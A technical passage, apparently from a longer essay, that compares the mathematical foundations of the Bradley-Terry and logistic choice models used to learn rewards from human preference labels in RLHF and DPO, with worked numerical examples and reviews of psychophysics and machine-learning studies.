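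An appendix to the PMPO paper avoids this by dividing exp(f) and exp(−f) by their sum, separately for each answer. The probability of success is then 1/(1 + exp(−2f)), which is logistic in the score. Under the exactly-one rule, this gives the Bradley-Terry model with β = 2. But conditioning on success no longer multiplies the reference policy by an exponential of reward. For scores of 3, 2 and 1, the success probabilities are 0.998, 0.982 and 0.881, so a uniform reference policy hardly changes, becoming 0.349, 0.343 and 0.308. Subtracting 3 from every score would make no difference under the exponential form, but here it changes the result to 0.785, 0.187 and 0.028.

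This means that a developer can't interpret the two exponential scores as the probabilities of a single yes-or-no variable. It doesn't undermine the experiments, where every answer counted as either a success or a failure and the two probabilities were 0 and 1.

### A logistic alternative in a model of exploration

Piray (2026), in *Not all uncertainty is alike*, adopts a logistic success probability for different reasons. Piray considers an agent that chooses repeatedly among options whose true values drift over time, and that sees only noisy outcomes. The agent should sometimes try an option that looks worse, to learn whether that option has improved. Piray proves that the value of such exploration never falls as an option drifts faster, and never rises as its outcomes become noisier, because a noisier outcome reveals less.

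To get a practical rule, he attaches a success variable to every future outcome and conditions on success throughout. In an appendix he repeats the derivation with the exponential. He notes that exp(r) exceeds 1 whenever r is positive, so it isn't a proper probability, but regards this as harmless for the inference. The real problem is how it handles noise. If an outcome equals the true value x plus normal noise with variance s, the average of exp(outcome) is

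exp(x) × exp(s/2).

The second factor doesn't depend on x, so it cancels when the agent conditions on success. Noise in the outcomes therefore affects the agent's willingness to explore only through the agent's overall uncertainty about the option. By contrast, averaging over noise flattens a logistic curve, so the agent learns less about x from success. At x = 1, for example, the probability of success is 0.731 without noise and about 0.575 with a noise variance of 25.

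In simulations with four options that differed in both drift and noise, the agent with logistic success lost 39 units of reward relative to perfect knowledge. An agent that never explored lost 59, and the agent with exponential success lost 164. The exponential agent also did worse than the one that never explored in the other two environments Piray tried. The size of its exploration bonus, which was 20 times its uncertainty about each option (measured as a variance), may partly explain these results. Piray reports no test with a smaller bonus, although his mathematical point about noise doesn't depend on such a test.

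These agents are simulated and always take the option with the highest index instead of choosing at random, so the model provides no evidence about labellers. It does show that the exponential form is optional even within this tradition, and that replacing it can change behaviour considerably.

### The two exponentials in DPO

DPO relies on one exponential for the labeller and another for the policy. Conditioning on success reproduces the policy's exponential but does not explain the labeller's.

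Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, write the policy formula in a way that makes the difference easy to see. In the notation used here, the best policy π* satisfies

log(π*(i)/π*(j)) = log(π_ref(i)/π_ref(j)) + (r_i − r_j)/λ.

The labeller's log-odds are r_i − r_j. Suppose the reference policy produces A with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.3, so its log-odds for A over B are −1.10. With λ = 1, the best policy has log-odds of −0.10 and produces A slightly less often than B. With λ = 0.5, the best policy has log-odds of 0.90 and produces A about two and a half times as often as B. The labeller picks A with probability 0.731 in both cases.

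Yang and colleagues argue that DPO's derivation relies on an unstated assumption that the best policy favours whichever answer the labeller prefers. The example with λ = 1 violates this assumption, yet DPO's substitution still recovers the correct gaps in reward there, as shown earlier. Given enough comparisons from a labeller who follows the Bradley-Terry model, DPO's loss is lowest at the same policy that maximises reward minus the penalty. The potential problem is that this policy prefers B. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that training with a separate reward model can also produce such a policy, as the best compromise between reward and the penalty. Their method adds constraints to push the policy towards the answers people prefer.

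If labellers followed the draw-and-keep rule, a single success variable could produce the exponentials in both the Bradley-Terry model and the policy formula. With the probability of success proportional to exp(r), their choices would follow the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, and conditioning the reference policy on success would give the policy formula with λ = 1.

Under the exactly-one rule this doesn't work. The Bradley-Terry model then requires logistic success probabilities, such as the 0.731, 0.5 and 0.269 above. Conditioning a reference policy of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 on this success gives 0.190, 0.390 and 0.420, whereas the policy formula gives 0.343, 0.379 and 0.279. DPO's algebra also fails. If Z is the reference policy's overall rate of success on the prompt, the probability that an answer succeeds is Z × π(y)/π_ref(y), and Z doesn't cancel when we compare the odds of success for two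 answers. A developer who thinks labellers follow the exactly-one rule can still use DPO, but has to derive the policy formula from the penalty rather than from the labeller's success variable.

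## Whether the four routes are independent

The table below compares the four arguments. Boltzmann rationality has three rows because its three derivations rest on different assumptions.

| Route | Premise | Whom it describes | Where the exponential comes from | Meaning of β | Same β in every choice set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice axiom | The odds of two options don't depend on the rest of the set | Anyone whose choices we can count | An extra assumption that only reward differences matter | Log-odds per unit of reward | Yes, the axiom requires it |
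| Gumbel noise | Each total is reward plus independent Gumbel noise | A person with fluctuating impressions, or a population with varied tastes | Derived from the noise | 1 / scale of the noise | Yes, if the noise keeps its scale |
| Maximum entropy | The analyst knows only the average shortfall from the best reward | The analyst | Derived from the entropy | Whatever value reproduces the shortfall | No, if the shortfall is fixed |
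| Costly effort | Departing from a default has a logarithmic cost | A person with limited resources | Derived from the cost | 1 / price of effort | Only if the price is fixed |
| Rational inattention | Information costs as much as it reduces entropy | A person who doesn't yet know the rewards | Derived from the cost | 1 / price of information | Yes at a fixed price, but the weights change |
| Optimality variable | The chance of success is exponential in reward | A policy, not a person | Assumed | 1 / temperature | The designer decides |

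The same β can therefore mean different things. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, it measures how rational the person is. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) applies the exponential link to ideally rational people who submit strategies to a game and differ only in private context and secondary aims. There, β is "not a bound on rationality", and it stays finite as long as those people differ.

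### One quantity in three derivations

Despite these differences, noise, costly effort and the optimality variable all lead to the same quantity. Set β = 1, and let Z be the sum of exp(r_j) over the n options on offer. Then log Z equals each of the following:

- the largest possible value of Σ p_i r_i + H(p), the average reward plus the entropy
- the average of the largest r_i + X_i, minus 0.577, where the X_i are independent standard Gumbel noise
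- log P(O = 1) + log n + c, when all n options are equally likely beforehand.

Here c is the constant that keeps the probability of success from exceeding 1.

As in the earlier proof for costly effort, average reward plus entropy equals log Z − D(p‖q), where q is the exponential link. The sum's largest value is therefore log Z.

With Gumbel noise, the largest total is at most x when every X_i is at most x − r_i. The noise terms are independent, so this has probability

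Π exp(−exp(r_i − x)) = exp(−Z e^(−x)),

which is a Gumbel distribution shifted up by log Z. Its mean is log Z + 0.577.

The probability of success, averaged over n equally likely options, is Σ exp(r_i − c)/n, or Z e^(−c)/n. Taking logarithms gives the last expression.

For rewards of 3, 2 and 1, log Z is 3.4076, and three other calculations give the same number. Under the exponential link, the average reward is 2.5752 and the entropy is 0.8324, which add up to 3.4076. The largest noisy total averages 3.9848, and subtracting the mean of the noise, 0.5772, gives 3.4076. With c = 3, the average probability of success is 0.5011, and adding its log (−0.6910), the log of the number of options (log 3 = 1.0986) and c gives 3.4076.

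Because the expressions agree for all rewards, they also change at the same rate when one option's reward changes, and that rate is the probability of choosing the option. If A's reward rises by 0.01, log Z rises by about 0.0067, which is 0.01 times A's probability of 0.665. For a noisy chooser, this is because she gains the extra 0.01 only when she picks A. For the optimality variable, the same rate is the probability that A was the option chosen, given success.

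Fosgerau and colleagues explain how entropy enters the noise model. The person picks a low-reward option only when its noise is unusually high. With Gumbel noise, an option's noise when the person picks it averages 0.577 − log q_i, which is 0.985 for A, 1.985 for B and 2.985 for C. Averaged over all the person's choices, the noise of the chosen option is 0.577 plus the entropy. So the entropy that the other model adds to reward equals, up to a constant, the average noise of the chosen option in the noise model.

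### Noise and cost in general

Economists have known about this connection for decades. *A Representative Consumer Theory of the Logit Model* (Anderson, de Palma and Thisse, 1988) derives the exponential link for market demand without any randomness. It models a single consumer who maximises a utility with an entropy term, which it interprets as a taste for variety.

Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002), in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play*, proved a much more general result while studying how players learn in repeated games. For any noise that is added to reward, has a distribution that doesn't depend on reward, and meets some smoothness conditions, there is a penalty on choice probabilities that produces exactly the same choices. The penalty for a distribution p is the largest value of Σ p_i r_i − W(r) over all r, where W(r) is the average of the largest noisy reward. For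 Gumbel noise, this penalty is the negative of the entropy, apart from a constant.

The converse is false. Hofbauer and Sandholm show that when there are four or more options, no noise distribution reproduces the choices of someone whose cost is −Σ log p_i. Suppose one option has probability 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each. If two of those three improve, a noisy chooser switches away from the third exactly when at least one of the improvements alone would have made her switch, so the third can't lose more than the sum of its losses from the separate improvements. But with this cost, raising the reward of one of the two by 5 takes 0.20 percentage points from the third, while raising both by 5 takes 0.42, which is more than twice as much. *Analysis of Discrete Choice Models* (2015) concludes that models with a cost strictly include those with noise.

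Rational inattention overlaps with costly effort in much the same way. According to *Modeling information acquisition* (2025), a broad family of information costs leads to the same behaviour as a direct cost on choice probabilities, provided that prior beliefs treat the options symmetrically. The exponential link results when the cost is entropy.

Hofbauer and Sandholm also connect these models to Luce's. Suppose each option's probability is its share of total strength, and strength is an increasing, differentiable function of reward. If either additive noise or a cost on probabilities can produce these choices, strength must be exponential in reward, because both models already contain the difference premise. Adding 10 to every reward doesn't change which noisy total is largest. It also adds 10 to the value of every distribution for someone who weighs reward against effort, so the best distribution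 stays the same. The premise missing from Luce's theorem therefore enters the other derivations when the analyst adds noise to reward or subtracts a cost from it. If labellers respond to ratios of rewards instead, all these arguments fail.

### What a good fit supports

Yellott calls two theories equivalent for a type of experiment if no possible result would let us reject one in favour of the other. By this definition, the choice axiom is equivalent to independent Gumbel noise when people choose the best option from complete collections of pairs and larger sets. Yellott remarks that for someone who already accepts the axiom, the noise would be "redundant excess baggage".

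Logarithmic effort with a uniform default gives the same choice probabilities as Gumbel noise, so a good fit to the exponential link is not separate evidence for each of Luce, random utility and bounded rationality. For most noise distributions, random utility models are an alternative to Boltzmann rationality, as Tan and colleagues present them. If the noise is Gumbel, however, the same choice data support both.

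The models can still differ on how well off people are. Suppose C is added to a set containing only A and B. If the noise represents real differences in taste, the average value of what people get rises by 0.094, because some of them prefer C. If the noise comes from limited effort and the default is uniform, a person's reward net of effort falls from 2.62 to 2.31, because she now has a bad option to rule out. The choice probabilities are the same in both accounts, so a designer can't use them to decide whether to offer C.

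### Does the variety of mechanisms make the formula safer?

One could reply that this variety is an advantage, because we don't know whether labellers have fluctuating impressions, varied tastes or limited patience. If each of these leads to the exponential link, we can use the link without knowing which one describes the labellers.

However, fluctuating impressions lead to the link only if the noise is Gumbel, and limited patience only if the cost is logarithmic. The table below shows what happens when we change these assumptions slightly. In every row, A beats B with probability 0.731 when only those two are available. The last row keeps the logarithmic cost but lets the default depend on which options are available. The default is uniform in pairs. When all three options are available, B gets half of it, and A and C share the other half because they are similar.

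| Premise | A over C | A from all three | B from all three | C from all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel noise, or logarithmic cost with a uniform default | 0.881 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Normal noise | 0.891 | 0.688 | 0.246 | 0.066 |
| Quadratic cost | 0.962 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 |
| Logarithmic cost with a default that depends on the set | 0.881 | 0.534 | 0.393 | 0.072 |

Normally distributed noise gives choice probabilities close to those of the exponential link. Under the quadratic cost, the person picks C over B 27% of the time when only those two are available, but never picks C when A is also available. The changing default halves the odds of A against B, from 2.72 to 1.36.

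Other small changes also produce choice rules that differ from the exponential link. *Nested replicator dynamics, nested logit choice, and similarity-based learning* (2024) keeps an entropy cost but applies it separately to groups of similar options and to the options within each group. This gives the nested logit model, in which an added option can take more choices from its own group than from others. *Random Utility Models with Skewed Random Components* (2024) examines mirror-image Gumbel noise and mentions a long-standing belief that using it instead of ordinary Gumbel noise makes no practical difference. As shown earlier, the two give the same choice probabilities for every pair of options but not for larger sets.

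The reply is also wrong because a second possible mechanism doesn't by itself make the link more likely. Suppose that one in ten plausible noise distributions and one in ten plausible effort costs give the exponential link. If we don't know whether noise or effort is responsible, the chance that the link is correct is still one in ten, however we divide our confidence between them. Adding a mechanism helps only if a larger share of its plausible versions lead to the link. We have no reason to expect this of costly effort, since by Hofbauer and Sandholm's theorem, for any smooth noise model there is an effort cost that produces the same choices.

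The limit theorem for maxima provides a better kind of robustness, because many different distributions of single impressions lead to nearly Gumbel noise. But it applies only to people who judge an option by their best impression of it. Most of the mechanisms do support the weaker claim that people choose better options more often and that the size of the reward gap matters.

A cost does become testable when the same one has to apply to every choice set. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, study costs that add up over the options, and characterise them by a condition that generalises Luce's axiom. If c(p) is the cost for one option and c′ is its slope, the best choice probabilities satisfy

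c′(p_i) − c′(p_j) = r_i − r_j

in every set where the person picks both options some of the time. With the entropy cost, the left-hand side is the log-odds, which gives Luce's axiom. With a quadratic cost, it is proportional to p_i − p_j, so adding an option leaves the difference between the probabilities unchanged instead of their ratio.

### Where the predictions differ

Models that agree on a fixed set of options can differ when the circumstances of the choice change. Suppose β is 1 and a person picks A over B with probability 0.731.

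Under the choice axiom, adding an exact copy of B lowers A's probability from 0.731 to 0.576, because B's strength now counts twice. Independent Gumbel noise gives the same result. If the two copies share their noise, as they would if the noise represented a taste for that kind of answer, A stays at 0.731. *Additive RUM* (Lee, 2024) gives a similar example with a train and two buses. When the four rankings that keep the buses next to each other are equally common, the train gets half the choices and each bus gets a quarter.

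Costly effort predicts that A is chosen with probability 0.576 if the default is uniform over the three options, but 0.731 if the two copies of B split its original share. The optimality variable gives the same results, with the reference policy in place of the default. A rationally inattentive person who knows the copies are identical still chooses A with probability 0.731, because only the copies' combined weight affects her reward. Maximum entropy with a fixed shortfall also keeps A at 0.731, but β rises from 1 to 1.69.

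Doubling the stakes widens the gap in reward from 1 to 2. If the noise stays the same, or if a unit of effort still offsets the same amount of reward, the probability of choosing A rises to 0.881. If expected reward stays the same amount below the maximum, the probability rises to 0.866. It stays at 0.731 for a person who can spend only a fixed amount of effort. It also stays there for someone whose noise comes from miscounting black cells, if she gets two euros per cell instead of one and looks no more carefully, because her errors in euros double along with the reward. Luce's axiom by itself does not determine the effect of stakes, since it only compares choice sets in which each option keeps its strength.

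Shortening the time also has different effects under different routes. If people know what they want and choices vary because tastes differ, a moderate deadline should change little. If impressions fluctuate and hurried impressions are noisier, A's probability should fall towards one half. If choosing carefully takes effort, less time should push A's probability towards its default, which may be far from one half. Suppose a labeller picks B three times in four by habit, perhaps because it is longer. With β = 1 she picks A with probability 0.475, and as β falls to zero this drops to 0.25. Only an experiment that varies the deadline can separate this habit from a higher reward for B.

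A final test is to change what the labeller expects before she reads the answers, for instance by telling her how often answers from a particular source are good. As the earlier example showed, a rationally inattentive labeller is less likely to pick a good answer if she expects less of it. Models with fixed rewards and noise, or with a fixed default, predict no change, because the answers are the same. The comparison has to use one set of rewards for both conditions, because an analyst who fits new rewards in each condition can match the labeller's choices with the plain exponential link and so can't tell the models apart.

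## Which curve fits pairwise choices, and how much depends on it

For choices between two answers, the exponential link predicts a logistic curve, while Thurstone's theory predicts a cumulative normal curve. Researchers can test either curve by using two choice probabilities to predict a third. They can't plot choices against true gaps in reward, because they learn the rewards only from the choices.

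### Predicting a third probability from two

Suppose that a person picks A over B with probability 0.75 and B over C with probability 0.75. Each curve turns 0.75 into a gap in reward. Adding the two gaps gives the gap between A and C, and the curve turns this sum back into a probability. If F is the curve and F⁻¹ its inverse,

P(A over C) = F(F⁻¹(P(A over B)) + F⁻¹(P(B over C))).

Suppose A is chosen over B with probability 0.75, and B over C with the same probability. Under the logistic curve, the odds multiply (the product rule), so odds of 3 for each of these pairs give odds of 9 for A over C, a probability of 0.900. Under the normal curve, a probability of 0.75 corresponds to a gap of 0.674 standard deviations, and doubling that gap gives a probability of 0.911 for A over C.

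A third candidate is the Laplace curve, which results from exponentially distributed noise. The chance of picking the worse option shrinks by the same factor with each unit of gap. In the example it halves each time, from 0.5 for equal options to 0.25 and then 0.125, so A beats C with probability 0.875. The table adds an option D, which loses to C with probability 0.75.

| Choice | Logistic | Normal | Laplace |
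|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| A over C | 0.900 | 0.911 | 0.875 |
| A over D | 0.964 | 0.978 | 0.938 |

In principle, tests of this kind can identify the curve completely. Yellott proves that if two curves agree on all such predictions, they differ only in the unit of reward. A normal curve would also determine the distribution of the noise, provided the noise terms are independent. Harald Cramér proved in 1936 that two independent variables can have a normal sum only if both are normal, and the same holds for a difference. Thurstone seems to have assumed this nine years before the proof. By contrast, several kinds of noise produce the logistic curve, as shown earlier.

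### How many comparisons the test needs

Luce's 1959 book included a table showing that his axiom and Thurstone's normal model predict nearly the same probabilities for pairwise choices. If we stretch the normal curve to match the logistic as closely as possible, the two never differ by more than 0.01.

A researcher needs about 5,300 comparisons of A with C to have an 80% chance of telling 0.900 from 0.911 at the 5% significance level, assuming she knows the other two probabilities exactly. If she must estimate all three, she needs about 10,000 comparisons of each pair. The Laplace curve is easier to rule out, since telling 0.900 from 0.875 takes about 1,200 comparisons when the other probabilities are known.

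More lopsided pairs can distinguish the curves with fewer comparisons, but occasional mistakes, such as pressing the wrong button, can hide the difference. If A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.9 each, the logistic curve predicts 0.988 for A over C and the normal curve predicts 0.995. Without mistakes, about 1,550 comparisons would separate them. But someone who follows the normal curve and answers at random 1.6% of the time also picks A over C with probability 0.988, so these choices can't distinguish her from a careful person who follows the logistic curve.

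Her slips make little difference when the first two probabilities are 0.75. She then picks A over C with probability 0.909, compared with 0.900 for the logistic curve. So the researcher could still tell the two people apart, but only by using the moderate pairs, where the test now takes about 9,000 comparisons.

### Pecking, prestige and loudness

Several curves often fit the same pairwise data well. The zoologist Richard Dawkins proposed a threshold model of choice in 1969 and tested it on pecking. In his model, excitation varies from moment to moment, and each option has a threshold, lower for options the animal prefers. If excitation passes only one threshold, the animal picks that option. If it passes both, the animal picks at random, and if it passes neither, the animal waits.

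Suppose that excitation passes B's threshold half as often as it passes A's. The animal picks A whenever excitation passes only A's threshold, and in half of the remaining cases, so it picks A with probability 0.75. If C's threshold is higher than B's by the same proportion as B's is higher than A's, excitation passes C's threshold a quarter as often as A's, and the animal picks A over C with probability 0.875. The Laplace curve predicts the same probabilities, although this model adds no noise to rewards.

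Yellott reports that the threshold model, Luce's axiom and Thurstone's normal model all fit Dawkins's large collection of pairwise data very well. But the threshold model makes a strange prediction for three options. If A is the most attractive and C the least, the animal picks C only when excitation passes all three thresholds, and then only a third of the time. B's threshold doesn't affect this probability, so making B more attractive would take no choices away from C as long as B stays between A and C. Yellott considers this much too strong to be generally true. He suggests that the model succeeded with pairs because, for pairs alone, it happens to coincide with a model of Thurstone's type. A model can therefore fit a lot of pairwise data even if it is wrong about how the animal chooses.

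*Luce's Axiom and Occupational Prestige* (Skvoretz, Windell and Fararo, 1974) tested the axiom on human evaluations by asking people to compare occupations in pairs, or to rank them, by prestige. It found "qualified support" for the axiom, but not for Luce's further postulate that people rank options by repeatedly choosing the best of those that remain. Judging prestige is closer to what labellers do than judging a sound is, though it still differs from saying which occupation one would like to have. Unless people judged each pair thousands of times, results that agree with the axiom would also agree with the normal curve.

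The most detailed experiment concerns perception. In *Theoretical and empirical comparison of Luce's choice model and logistic Thurstone model*, Kornbrot (1978) had two students listen to one-second tones at eight volumes, half a decibel apart, and press a key from 1 to 8 to identify each one. Each student judged about 2,000 tones with neutral payoffs, gaining 10 points for a correct answer and losing 2 for any error. Each also judged at least 2,400 tones with biased payoffs, losing 9 points for an overestimate but only 1 for an underestimate.

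With only two tones and two keys, Luce's model and the logistic curve make the same predictions, but with eight of each they conflict. In Thurstone's model, the student compares a noisy impression of the tone with the boundaries between categories. If the noise makes the curve logistic, the odds of answering at or below a given key should differ between any two tones by the same ratio for every key. Kornbrot's counts for one student, with biased payoffs, give ratios of 5.2, 4.2, 4.3 and 4.4 between the third and fourth softest tones for the first four keys.

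In Luce's model for this task, the strength of each key is the student's bias towards it times the similarity between its tone and the one just played. Similarities multiply along a single scale of loudness, so moving from the third tone to the fourth multiplies the strengths of keys 2 and 3 by the same factor, and the student should press them in the same proportion for both tones. But the student pressed key 3 less often than key 2 for the third tone (100 times against 159) and more often for the fourth (128 against 89). With biased payoffs, all twelve checks of this kind failed at the 10% level.

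Kornbrot also fitted the models to the full tables of answers. For the same student and payoffs, the chi-squared measure of misfit was 289 for Luce's model, 22 for the logistic version of Thurstone's and 32 for the normal version. Chance alone would produce about 23. The logistic curve fitted slightly better than the normal curve on three of the four tables and slightly worse on the other, and neither was rejected at the 5% level. Kornbrot had expected this, citing a 1965 paper by Burke and Zinnes that considered the two curves too similar to distinguish by experiment.

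Kornbrot therefore rejects "Luce's choice model" but not the logistic curve. The experiment is evidence against giving each of several ordered categories its own strength. This could matter to developers who ask labellers to rate how much better one answer is, from "much worse" to "much better". A logistic curve with boundaries between the categories would be the safer model for such labels, though this evidence comes from only two students judging loudness.

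### What labels of language-model answers can reveal

Ordinary preference data are badly suited to these tests. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, note that each answer typically appears in only one comparison. Every curve then fits perfectly, because for any probability there is a gap in reward that produces it. A reward model connects the comparisons by giving similar answers similar rewards, but if it fits badly, the cause may be either the network or the curve.

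Chatbot arenas, where the public votes on answers from two competing models, provide many more comparisons per option. Sun and colleagues cite one with 130 models and more than 1.7 million votes. That averages about 200 votes per pair of models, well short of 10,000, although one could combine the evidence from many triples. The prompts and voters also change from vote to vote, and pooling different people's choices can itself break the product rule, as earlier examples showed.

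A direct test would have labellers compare all three pairs in each of many sets of three answers. Asking one person about the same pair repeatedly would not work, because she would remember her earlier choice. The researcher would instead have to pool sets with similar choice probabilities, or pool labellers, and justify assuming that the pooled sets or labellers share a curve.

### When the order is enough

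Sun and colleagues argue that developers don't need a theory of how people choose. They assume only that a labeller's chance of picking the better answer rises with the gap in reward, from 0.5 up to 1, along a curve of any shape. The aim is then "order consistency", meaning that the learned scores rank answers in the same order as the true rewards.

A model that predicts the labels well enough provably also gets most of the true order right. But this guarantee requires the model to agree with more than 85% of the labels. No model can do that if labellers pick the better answer 73% of the time, as in the running example for A and B. The guarantee therefore covers labellers who seldom make mistakes, for whom the shape of the curve matters least.

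One alternative to the Bradley-Terry model is an ordinary classifier. It is trained on each answer separately, labelled as a winner or a loser, and the log-odds it assigns to an answer being a winner serve as that answer's score. If A, B and C have rewards 3, 2 and 1, and each meets the other two equally often, they win 81%, 50% and 19% of their comparisons (at β = 1). Their scores are then 1.42, 0 and −1.42, which keeps the order of the rewards but widens the gaps from 1 to 1.42.

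The classifier can rank answers in the wrong order if they are compared with answers of different quality. An answer with a reward of 2 that is only compared with answers of reward 1 wins 73% of the time, while an answer with a reward of 3 that is only compared with answers of reward 4 wins 27%. Unlike the classifier, the Bradley-Terry model accounts for the quality of the competing answer, provided that other comparisons connect the two groups.

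Sun and colleagues compared the two methods in more than 12,000 runs, with six language models and two sets of prompts. An existing reward model replaced human labellers. It scored both answers and picked the higher-scoring one with a probability logistic in the score gap, and varying β gave error rates between 5% and 38%. To test each learned reward model, they generated 500 answers per prompt, had the learned model pick one, and checked that answer's score under the original reward model.

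The classifier usually selected better answers than the Bradley-Terry model. Its advantage grew as the labels became noisier, but the Bradley-Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. The simulated labellers followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so using the correct curve was evidently not enough to give the best selections.

The experiments don't test the effect of using an incorrect curve, since every run drew its labels from the logistic. They also can't measure any harm from distorted gaps between rewards, because picking the best of 500 answers depends only on how the rewards rank them.

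Another set of runs compared answers to different prompts, which improved the results substantially, especially when the two answers to each prompt were of similar quality. Such comparisons also match each answer against a wider variety of others, and they determine the constant for each prompt that same-prompt comparisons leave open. They are easy for a reward model, which scores every answer on the same scale, but harder for a human labeller, who would have to decide, for example, whether a good recipe is better than a passable poem.

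### When the size of a gap matters

The three curves differ most for strong preferences. The table shows the gap each curve implies at higher choice probabilities, where one unit is the gap that produces a probability of 0.75.

| P(better option) | Logistic | Normal | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 2.32 |
| 0.99 | 4.18 | 3.45 | 5.64 |
| 0.999 | 6.29 | 4.58 | 8.97 |

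These differences can change what an agent does. Suppose a labeller picks A over B with probability 0.75 and B over C with probability 0.99. The agent can produce B for certain or take a gamble that produces A with probability 0.79 and C otherwise. Let the reward gap between A and B be one unit. Compared with B, the gamble changes the reward by an average of −0.09 units under the logistic curve, so the agent chooses B, but by +0.07 units under the normal curve, so it takes the gamble.

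Strong preferences are also the hardest to measure. In Sun and colleagues' convergence theory for the Bradley-Terry model, an error in a choice probability p produces an error in the reward gap roughly 1/(p(1 − p)) times as large. An error of 0.001 therefore shifts the gap by about 0.005 when p is 0.75 and by about 0.1 when p is 0.99. They recommend comparing answers that are fairly close in reward. This makes the estimates more stable and keeps the comparisons in the range where the logistic and normal curves nearly agree.

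Knowing the order of the rewards may not be enough, even when outcomes are certain. Suppose that the reference policy produces A, B and C equally often, and that the developers limit the trained policy to a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.266 from it. If the true rewards are 3, 2 and 1, the best policy within this limit produces the three answers with probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If a reward model gets the order right but learns rewards of 3, 2.9 and 1, the policy with the highest average learned reward within the same limit has probabilities 0.510, 0.449 and 0.040. Its average true reward is 2.47 instead of 2.58, because much of the permitted divergence is used to make B more common.

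### Learning the curve along with the policy

*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) looks for the best policy within a limit of this kind without assuming a particular curve. It expresses rewards through the policy, as DPO does. Its only assumption about labellers is that the probability of preferring one answer is an increasing function of the reward gap, and that this function is the same for every pair.

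The gaps and the curve can both be learned from the same choices if the comparisons share answers. With unrelated pairs, a distortion of the curve could always cancel an opposite distortion of the gaps. But the gaps between three answers to the same prompt have to add up. If A is one unit above B and B is one unit above C, then A must be two units above C, so a distortion can't leave the small gaps at one and stretch the large gap to three. Kallus proves that, given comparisons with a rich enough range of gaps, only a change of unit preserves these sums. The unit doesn't matter here, because the limit on divergence determines how strongly the policy responds to reward. The three-answer test of a curve relies on the same additivity.

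Kallus develops three training methods. The first alternates between fitting the increasing curve that best matches the labels for the current policy and improving the policy with that curve held fixed. The second estimates the curve by averaging the labels of pairs with similar gaps, and updates this estimate as the policy changes. The third never estimates the curve. It sorts the pairs by the gap that the policy implies between the first answer and the second, and adjusts the policy so that pairs the first answer won rank above pairs it lost.

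That last method uses only an ordering, as Sun and colleagues recommend, but it orders the gaps between rewards instead of the answers. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 for answers A, B and C put them in the same order as rewards of 3, 2.9 and 1. But the gap between A and B equals the gap between B and C in the first case and is much smaller in the second, so labellers will disagree about A and B far more often in the second case. Kallus notes that a method which only predicts the winner of each pair ignores this information and may produce a policy that is best for a different reward.

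This reply to Sun and colleagues depends on all pairs sharing one curve. Labellers may well judge two short greetings more reliably than two long proofs, even when the gaps in reward are equal. If each pair can have its own curve, and the curves need only give even odds to equal answers, then choices show which answer is better but not by how much. Kallus grants that the gaps are then generally impossible to recover, except with very simple reward functions. Whether the order alone is enough for training is a separate question.

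Kallus tested the methods on simulated labellers whose curve was the average of two logistic curves, one shifted right by s and the other shifted left by s. When s is 0, the curve is an ordinary logistic. With ten possible answers and 1,000 comparisons, all the methods did well at s = 0, but DPO got worse as s grew. Kallus's second method collected the most reward at every value of s. The first held up as the curve changed but did less well overall. The third, which in practice relies on a logistic approximation, helped only when the curve was close to logistic.

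A second experiment fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on 5,000 simulated comparisons, with a larger reward model supplying the true rewards. The pattern was similar, though the third method was the most stable. Kallus asks readers to treat the result as qualitative because the experiment had only four repetitions.

The most extreme curve in these experiments, with s = 1.5, is very different from the normal and Laplace curves. A simulated labeller picks the better answer with probability 0.56 when the gap is 1 and 0.94 when it is 2. If she prefers A to B and B to C with probability 0.56 each, the logistic curve predicts that she will prefer A to C with probability 0.62, rather than 0.94. A researcher who knew the first two probabilities could expose this error with about a dozen comparisons, whereas telling the logistic curve from the normal takes 5,300. The experiments therefore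 show that an easily detected mistake harms DPO, but they don't measure the harm from a mistake as subtle as using the logistic curve for labellers who follow the normal one. That mistake would mostly affect the rewards inferred from very strong preferences.

### When the probabilities fit no set of rewards

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, calculate how much DPO can lose when the Bradley-Terry model is false. For any three answers A, B and C, they add the log-odds of A over B, of B over C and of C over A. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, each of these is a difference in reward, so the sum is zero. They square the sum and average it over random sets of three answers to get the "triangle-curl", which is zero exactly when the model holds.

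In the earlier example with two probabilities of 0.75, the sum is 1.099 + 1.099 − 2.330 = −0.133 for a labeller whose choices follow the normal curve, and 0.251 for one whose choices follow the Laplace curve. The squares of these sums are 0.018 and 0.063.

Wills and colleagues prove that a flexible enough network can achieve an average −log P penalty per comparison that exceeds the lowest possible for any predictor by at most 1/24 of the triangle-curl. If the triangle-curl were 0.018, the excess would be at most 0.00075. For comparison, even a perfect predictor has an average penalty of 0.562 on a pair where one option is chosen with probability 0.75. The logistic curve therefore describes pairwise choices almost as well as possible when they actually follow a normal curve.

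A larger network can't remove the loss, because no assignment of rewards makes the log-odds add up. If all actual and predicted choice probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, the excess is also at least δ²/6 times the triangle-curl.

The paper connects the penalty to behaviour through the share of comparisons in which training raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the other's. This share falls short of the best possible by at most the square root of twice the excess penalty, which is about four percentage points in the example. That is a worst case, and the shortfall would be zero for a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the normal labeller's choices among A, B and C, because the model would still put them in the right order.

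A nonzero triangle-curl can come from two problems that need different remedies. Suppose that labellers pick A over B, B over C and C over A, each with probability 0.6. The log-odds sum to 1.22, and since no rewards can put A above B, B above C and C above A, changing the curve wouldn't help. But rewards that fit the choices of the labeller on the normal curve do exist. If we convert her choice probabilities into reward gaps with the normal curve instead of the logistic, the gaps add up exactly. Kallus's methods could recover her rewards, but they can't remove the cycle in the first example.

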